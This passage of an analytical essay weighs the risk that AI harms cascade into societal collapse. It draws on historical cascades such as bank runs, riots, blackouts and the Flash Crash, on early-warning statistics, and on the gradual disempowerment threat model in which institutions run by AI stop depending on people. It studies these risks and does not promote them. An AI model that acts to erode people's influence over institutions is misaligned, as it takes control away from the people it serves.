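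Sienicki and Sienicki cite the same model but draw a narrower conclusion: "Interconnection alone does not establish that propagation will occur." To show that a failure would spread, someone must identify the dependencies that would carry it and explain why backups and emergency procedures wouldn't stop it. Systems may also fail together because of a common cause, in which case cutting the links between them would not help. Links can also help systems recover, as when Spain used power from France and Morocco to restart its grid.

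Kasirzadeh expects a superintelligence to reach every part of society, but ordinary AI systems to affect particular clusters of institutions. This part of her account makes worldwide collapse harder to explain, because several clusters would have to fail and worsen one another's failures before the whole system was in danger.

The most dangerous links are probably those that damage the response to a crisis. If communications fail, repair crews can't coordinate, so the outage lasts longer. Sienicki and Sienicki add that several safeguards may fail together if they all rely on the same network or institution. In the model of damage and repair, these failures lower the capacity for repair, so they deserve more attention than the number of links between systems.

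### Would the loss be permanent?

The claim that the collapse would be irreversible is the weakest of the five. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life everywhere.

This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, and economies recovered. Greece also recovered from the fall of its Bronze Age palaces, although it took centuries. Kemp's image of a ladder without rungs suggests that a modern society would have further to fall. That is a reason to expect more deaths and a slower recovery, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild.

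In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) mention an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability, but they say that a case for irrecoverable collapse has to explain why people would permanently lose the knowledge, organisation or resources they need to rebuild a viable civilisation. Failure to recover by a certain date is not enough, since recovery might come later. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with wars and a failed global response. She writes that recovery would then be extremely hard and that collapse could be irreversible, but she doesn't say what would stop later generations from recovering.

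She does mention a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that is not necessarily existential. That version doesn't need the claim about permanence, so it is much easier to defend. It would also be reason enough to act, because a disaster can kill millions of people without ending civilisation.

### What if people resist?

Jedlička instead argues that gradual scenarios lack a proper account of how societies work, because they show people sliding towards catastrophe without seriously opposing it. The feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that slow or reverse a trend. For example, English labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI.

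Such resistance could begin before AI becomes very powerful. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of transformative AI become strong enough to redirect its development. People who expect AI to take over could then be frightened enough to stop it, making the prediction false. This is the reverse of a bank run, where the expectation of failure helps to cause it.

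The criticism is fair about the 2040 scenario, in which nobody manages to regulate AI effectively in 15 years, but less fair about Kasirzadeh's paper as a whole. She allows for partial recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, although their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely.

Opposition doesn't always slow a collapse, either. Protests might lead to better laws, or to repression and conflict, as they did in Syria. Jedlička expects conflict, and accepts that a gradual scenario could unfold as predicted for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His argument therefore makes a smooth slide into collapse seem less likely without making the future seem safer. He also admits that he hasn't worked out the conditions under which each social mechanism would matter most.

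### Losing influence while everything works

Jedlička treats Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment as the same kind of scenario, but they end very differently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which institutions keep running but people lose their influence over them.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies and governments serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Wages account for around 60% of American output, and consumer spending for around 70%. A government that neglects its people too badly loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states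 funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens' consent.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. If the state gave everyone an income from taxes on AI, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

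Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to get food and other basic goods. The loss of influence could begin with people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people want.

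Retired people are an obvious counterexample, since they do little paid work but are well looked after in many democracies. They can vote, and younger people care about them and expect to be old one day. This shows that people can keep political influence without economic power. But retired people today live among workers whom the state still needs, so their example is less reassuring about a society in which almost nobody works.

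The three outcomes are easy to confuse, because each could involve the same early harms.

| Outcome | Institutions | People's influence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but recoverable disaster | Many fail for a time | May shrink for a time | Possible, though it may take generations |
| Irreversible collapse | Fail for good | Survivors can't rebuild | Impossible |
| Permanent disempowerment | Keep running, perhaps very well | Lost for good | Impossible, though people may live comfortably |

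Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. Size alone doesn't make a disaster existential, since Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed about a third of its people. Disempowerment could be existential even without a disaster.

Measures that prevent one outcome may increase the risk of another. A government that let AI run its power grid, courts and emergency services might recover from shocks much faster, which would make collapse less likely, but it would also depend less on its people.

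### What would count for or against it

One objection to the hypothesis is that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how the world works and shows what to monitor. But a realistic theory still has to rule out some outcomes. Her hypothesis gives no date or threshold, so the absence of a collapse by 2040 would not refute it.

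Its claims about resilience are easier to test. If AI harms are weakening societies, recovery from similar shocks should take longer as the harms build up. Researchers could measure how long hospitals take to restore services after similarly sized cyberattacks, or how long public trust takes to return after a convincing fake. Slower recovery would support the hypothesis, especially if it appeared mainly where AI had caused the most harm. Evidence against it would include faster recovery, or particular kinds of incident becoming rarer once people have learned to prevent them.

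The order of failures would also be informative. If trouble in one system regularly led to trouble in the systems that depend on it, but not in similar systems that don't, that would support the claim that failure spreads. If systems failed together whether or not they were linked, a common shock would be the better explanation. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect dangerous AI behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often services recover after a disruption. High rates would count against the hypothesis, though only for disruptions of the size studied.

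A warning might not come in time. Scheffer and colleagues had eight centuries of yearly records, but AI has been in wide use for only a few years. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, a study of the same region, notes that it is hard to predict when a complex system is near a threshold and that researchers have rarely looked for early warning signals in societies. A large enough shock could also tip a society that had shown no sign of weakness.

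To track disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. If people's role shrank on these measures while services became more reliable, collapse would look less likely and disempowerment more likely.

None of these observations could show that a collapse would be permanent. The closest available evidence would be about what survivors would need to rebuild, such as seeds, tools, technical knowledge and people who can organise the work, and whether any plausible disaster could destroy these resources everywhere.

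## What the cases share and where they differ

Most local shocks stay local, and those that have spread did so in different ways. The table covers past events and one experiment, but not AI-driven crises, which are still mostly forecasts.

| Case | Trigger | Vulnerability | Links | Amplifier | Brake | Outcome | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1830 | First riots in Kent | Winter poverty, threshing machines | Fairs, nearby parishes | Riots encouraged riots nearby | Arrests, spring work, few targets left | Helped bring limited reform | Riots ended, reform lasted |
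| East Germany, 1989 | Marches in Leipzig | Hidden discontent | Churches, visible crowds | Each peaceful march drew more people | Threat of force, not carried out | Government fell | Permanent |
| Syria, 2011 | Torture of teenagers in Daraa | Anger at the state, perhaps drought | Funerals, news between cities | Killings led to more protests | Concessions, too late | Civil war | Concessions did not restore calm |
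| Germany, 1931 | Nordwolle's losses | Thin capital, short-term foreign deposits | A shared borrower, nervous depositors | Withdrawals | Bank holiday, too late | Bank failures, extra Nazi votes | Extra votes remained at the next two elections |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Loss on bonds | Uninsured deposits | Shared investors | Withdrawals | Full guarantee | Three banks failed, no general run | Other banks recovered |
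| Flash Crash, 2010 | Large automated sale | Few standing offers to buy | Linked markets | Sales led to more sales | Five-second halt | Brief crash | Almost complete within the day |
| Japan, 2011 | Earthquake and tsunami | Parts with no substitute | Supply chains | Stopped assembly lines | Repairs, other suppliers | Slower national growth | About a year |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Loss of a few power plants | Voltage near plants' limits | Shared grid | Each disconnection raised the voltage | Cut-off at the French border | Total blackout | Less than a day |
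| Late Bronze Age | Unknown, perhaps drought | Reliance on palaces and trade | Trade, alliances | Possibly lost trade and taxes | None known | Several states fell | Centuries |
| Naming game | Committed minority of 25% or more | No stake in the old name | Random pairs | Converts won over others | None | Most players switched | Not tested |

### Six conditions for a large cascade

The cases suggest six conditions under which a local shock spreads widely. None of them fits every case.

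1. Many units are close to their thresholds. Many Spanish power plants had protection settings just above the normal voltage range. But opinions are a poor guide to how close people are. In the baseline societies of the colour-choosing experiment, almost everyone came to want a change that never happened.

2. Links join the units, or a common cause hits them together. Japanese firms lost less the further they were from the disaster area along the supply chain. Links can also carry help, however, as when French power helped to restart the Spanish grid.

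3. The loop gain is above one. This was true of the Swing riots at their height and of American share futures for a few minutes in 2010. In Japan the gain was only a little over one-half, yet shortages still roughly doubled the damage. A runaway cascade needs this condition, but serious harm doesn't.

4. Buffers are smaller than the shock. Nordwolle's failure used up most of Danatbank's capital, and Hittite grain stores could not cover three dry years in a row. East Germany fits less well. Its leaders still had police and soldiers in October 1989 but held them back, so a reserve helps only if somebody is willing to use it.

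5. The cascade spreads faster than anyone can respond. The Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds. But a slow response was not the main problem in 1931, when the German authorities had about two months after Creditanstalt failed. They lacked gold and foreign loans.

6. A second system is ready to tip when the first one fails. Syria's protests became a war because soldiers deserted and foreign governments armed both sides. On the other hand, cities tied to Dresdner Bank lost as much income as Danatbank's cities without an extra swing to the Nazis, and no bank run or uprising followed the Iberian blackout.

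The last condition can also work in both directions. Lade, Abrams and colleagues (2023) give the example of Lake Chad, where the shrinking lake probably helped tip local conflict into violence. The violence then caused water and fishing management to break down, which damaged the lake further.

These six conditions overlap. Links, thin buffers and closeness to thresholds raise the loop gain. A very large shock can also make up for low vulnerability, as the earthquake did in Japan.

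Vulnerability is sometimes measurable in advance. Stulz (2023), in *Crisis Risk and Risk Management*, reports that a financial crisis is much more likely in the years after a period of fast credit growth and high asset prices. He adds that some other types of economic crisis don't seem predictable.

The sixth condition best distinguishes a catastrophe from a disruption that is only expensive. The damage spread from protest to armed conflict in Syria and from banking to politics in Germany, but it stayed mostly within the economy in Japan. However, this pattern is based on a handful of events, some of which are famous only because they ended so badly.

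### Why famous disasters mislead

Suppose drought strikes 900 very unequal states and 100 more equal ones, and 5% of each group collapses. Inequality makes no difference here, but a historian who studies only the 50 collapses will find that 45 of those states were very unequal, and may conclude that inequality caused the collapses. The historian could discover the mistake only by looking at the 950 survivors, of which 855 were also very unequal.

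Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, tried to avoid choosing cases by their outcome. They built a database of 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age, and included periods of turmoil whatever happened afterwards. The consequences varied widely, did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable.

FJehn (2024), in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, gives figures from an earlier draft of the study. About half of the crises involved a civil war, but only around 5% (roughly eight) ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, and the range was from less than a year to more than 200.

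The chance that an ordinary shock destroys a society is probably well below 5%. The database covers only societies that were already under serious stress, so it omits shocks that people absorbed easily, and FJehn suspects that it also misses very minor crises because they left fewer records. But it could also understate the risk, because the researchers found about 250 cases and dropped those with too little evidence, and a society that collapsed completely may have left very little. The data stop around the early 20th century, before most of the links that worry people today existed.

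Societies have fared very differently after similar shocks. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes droughts, floods and earthquakes after which outcomes ranged from continued stability to complete collapse, depending partly on each society's existing political and economic structures.

Riris and colleagues used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough index of prehistoric population. They measured 154 downturns in 16 regions, and in about a third of them the index fell by more than half. In 40% of the downturns, the index had regained at least nine-tenths of its starting level by the end, but the median downturn lasted 98 years. The researchers left out studies that had found no downturn, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often a shock had no visible effect.

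Financial markets provide larger samples. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) examined 3,514 yearly returns from stock markets around the world since 1900. In 58 cases, a market more than doubled in real terms in a single year. In four of those cases the market lost more than half its value the next year, and in another four it more than doubled again. Within five years, the market had halved in ten cases and doubled in 13. A crash was more likely after such a boom than in an ordinary year, but most booms did not end in one.

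US stock market records show how often a crash deepens. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, found 47 twelve-month periods in which share prices fell by at least 30%. Over the following year, prices fell by another 30% in 13 cases and recovered completely in seven. Over five years, they recovered completely in 21 cases and fell by another 30% in six. The periods overlap, so one crash can be counted many times and there were far fewer than 47 separate crashes.

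The United States is a selected case, because its stock market survived a civil war and two world wars. Goetzmann's worldwide figures include markets that closed after wars or revolutions, so they are a better guide to the worst outcomes. Neither study measures social collapse, and most of the crashes they count did not lead to it.

### Early warning signals

A society may take longer to recover from disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Suppose a fraction *r* of any disturbance remains after a year. If *r* is 0.2, a disturbance of 100 shrinks to 20 after one year and to 4 after two. If *r* is 0.9, the same disturbance takes 22 years to fall below 10. When each round of the feedback takes one year, *r* is the loop gain, and the system tips when *r* reaches one.

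Nobody needs to wait for a large shock to estimate *r*, because small shocks arrive all the time. When recovery is slow, this year's level still contains much of last year's disturbance, so each measurement resembles the one before it. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation, and in this simple model it equals *r*. Old disturbances also pile up on top of new ones, which makes the level swing more widely. If *s*² is the variance of the yearly shocks, the variance of the level is

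*s*²/(1 − *r*²).

As *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the variance grows about fivefold, although the shocks are no bigger. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method, known as critical slowing down, suits systems that gradually changing conditions push towards a threshold.

The pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies are the best-known success for early-warning signals. Scheffer and colleagues could not measure people's loyalty to the existing order, so they counted the trees felled for building each year. They removed the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving window, usually of 60 years. Both rose before four of the five transformations. The researchers estimated a 0.4% probability that chance alone would produce such a pattern in the autocorrelation. Maize harvests had also dipped sharply many times without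 causing a transformation, which fits the idea that the societies had become more fragile by the time they changed.

The researchers already knew when each period had ended, and they chose the exact dates by eye. A Pueblo leader with the same figures would have seen decades of rising instability but would not have known how much more it could rise. The abandonment of the Four Corners region in the late 1200s was the most dramatic of the five changes and the only exception. Scheffer and colleagues attribute it to outside causes, including a severe change in climate.

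But *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* did find a signal at Mesa Verde, in the same region, where settlement sizes became more varied before the catastrophe. They also became more varied at Zuni, where the transformation was much milder, though the variation was greater at Mesa Verde. Whether researchers find a warning may therefore depend on what they measure. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows mathematically that a quantity that mostly reflects the stable parts of a system can hide the warning until just before the system tips.

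Stock markets are the clearest case of the method failing. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, tested it on the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Autocorrelation rose only weakly, if at all, before each crash. Variance rose strongly, as the formula predicts if the shocks (*s*) grow while the speed of recovery (*r*) stays the same. The researchers conclude that the markets were not close to a tipping point and that increasingly strong shocks caused the crashes.

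Rising variance has a poor record as a warning of market crashes. Over 115 years of the Dow Jones index, Guttal and colleagues found 16 strong rises. Five came before the four great crashes, four before smaller crises and seven before no known crisis. Even this count is generous, because one rise counted as a warning of the October 1929 crash ended in May 1927. Another of the 16 rises began in December 1995, and an investor who sold then would have missed four years in which the index more than doubled.

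*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* looks for warnings in the changing links within financial networks. These links may reveal things that an index hides. False alarms, however, are a problem beyond financial markets. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the usual warning signals but never tip.

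### Why some cascades give no warning

An earthquake can tip a system that was recovering normally from disturbances the day before, so there is no warning sign to detect. A system may also fail before its recovery visibly slows if conditions worsen faster than it can adjust. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that the strength of the warning signals depends partly on the speed of the transition.

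Societies pose a further problem because people react to forecasts. A public warning that a bank is in danger can cause the run it predicts, and if a regulator guarantees the deposits in time, the warning will look like a false alarm. A run can also happen without a steady build-up of withdrawals when depositors have identical thresholds, as in Diamond's bank.

*Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (Bentley, Maddison and colleagues, 2014) gives a historical example of a change without warning. The number of British banks grew by about 2.7% a year until 1810, then suddenly began a two-century decline that nobody at the time seems to have expected. It is also easy to misread the standard warning signals. Twitter activity shows them before Christmas, but people tweet about Christmas because they know the date.

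Bentley and colleagues suggest studying people's thresholds and connections, and banks' reserves, rather than waiting for a pattern in a graph. This can show where a cascade could travel, but not when it will start. A related approach is to estimate how much of today's activity was caused by earlier activity, which amounts to measuring loop gain directly. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) proposes looking for this in news flows, but it is hard to tell whether coverage is growing because journalists are copying one another or because events are getting worse.

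Vague warnings may not change much either. Bentley and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated to stay below a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, but were less willing to when its position was uncertain, as it almost always is in real social systems.

### What brakes can do and what they cost

| Brake or buffer | Works best against | Fails when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
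| Deposit insurance or guarantee | Fear of what others will do | People doubt the promise | Others pay for losses, and banks may take more risks |
| Trading halt | A brief shortage of buyers | The losses are real | Nobody can trade, and fear of a halt can speed up selling |
| Separating networks | Failures that travel along links | The same cause hits both sides | Less help from outside |
| Spare capacity or stocks | Shortages and local failures | The same fault disables the spares | Idle equipment and storage |
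| Political concession | Protest over a specific demand | Violence has created a new grievance | Rulers give up power or money |

A believable guarantee can cost almost nothing if the bank is sound, but it is expensive if the bank has real losses. The American deposit insurer initially estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would cost about $16 billion, and it charged other banks, mostly large ones, to recover the money. A guarantee also gives depositors less reason to avoid risky banks, so regulators have to supervise the banks more closely.

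Separation both contains losses and shifts them. In the model with ten banks, it protected half the banks at the expense of the stricken bank's depositors. The Texas power grid has a similar trade-off. Its weak links to other grids make it less likely to import a failure, but in February 2021 they also limited how much power it could import.

Spare capacity is the simplest protection and the easiest to cut, since in most years it looks like waste. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota had suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips. When chips ran short worldwide in early 2021, Toyota kept its factories running longer than many competitors.

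A measure meant to interrupt a feedback loop must also suit that loop. Cutting off customers' power, for example, had different results in Texas and Spain.

Political concessions depend most on timing, and in Syria and Nepal they came only after the first killings. Rulers also rarely concede much. According to FJehn, most crises in the historical database led to no reforms, and worse crises did not lead to more reforms. Reforms followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of the others. This doesn't prove that revolutions cause reform, because new rulers may call their own programme a reform.

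The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, points out that England and Rome eased pressure at home by sending part of their populations abroad, which made reform easier. The people already living in the conquered or colonised lands suffered much of the harm this caused.

### Applying the conditions to AI

The evidence for an AI-driven cascade varies greatly by condition. In the table, "observed" means there is direct evidence for the condition, "assumed" means the scenario depends on the condition but there is no direct evidence for it, and "unknown" means nobody has measured the condition well enough to say whether it holds.

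| Condition | AI trading and debt | Layoffs and falling spending | Many small harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many units near thresholds | Partly observed: heavy borrowing by some firms and funds | Unknown: unemployment is low, but households' limits are unclear | Unknown |
| Links or common causes | Observed for loans and guarantees, unknown for shared trading models | Observed: workers' pay funds other firms' sales | Partly observed: many institutions share suppliers |
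| Loop gain above one | Unknown, apparently below one so far | Assumed | Assumed |
| Buffers smaller than the shock | Unknown, though the largest banks look strong | Assumed: benefits and interest rate cuts prove too weak | Assumed: repair can't keep up |
| Spread faster than response | Observed in automated trading, unknown for private loans | Assumed | Assumed |
| A second system ready to tip | Unknown | Partly observed: earlier automation shifted votes | Assumed |

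The financial danger has the most evidence behind it. Borrowing for data centres has grown quickly while technology shares have been expensive. This only partly resembles the combination that Stulz links to crises, because his finding concerns growth in total credit and AI debt is just one part of that. The number of firms that would have to sell at the same time matters more than the total debt.

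High share prices alone are weaker evidence of a coming fall. Goetzmann and colleagues examined about 100 booms in American industries since 1871, in which share prices at least doubled within two years and far outpaced the market. Prices afterwards were roughly flat on average, but they crashed in some industries and kept rising in others, so a boom is better evidence that outcomes will vary widely than that prices will fall.

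The crucial unknown in the layoff spiral is still whether companies automate faster when their sales fall. The evidence for automation's political effects is stronger than the evidence for the economic spiral that is supposed to precede them, since studies of robots found changes in voting without any collapse in spending.

The hypothesis about many small harms makes the most assumptions, but early warning signals suit it best because it describes a slow loss of resilience. A sudden sale by many copies of one trading model would give much less warning. The copies might have nearly identical thresholds, so few would sell early enough for anyone to notice.

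Even slow damage from AI would be hard to detect in yearly statistics, because Scheffer and colleagues mostly used 60-year windows. Daily records of small faults and repairs could provide enough measurements much sooner. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler reasons for slower repairs, such as a shortage of engineers.
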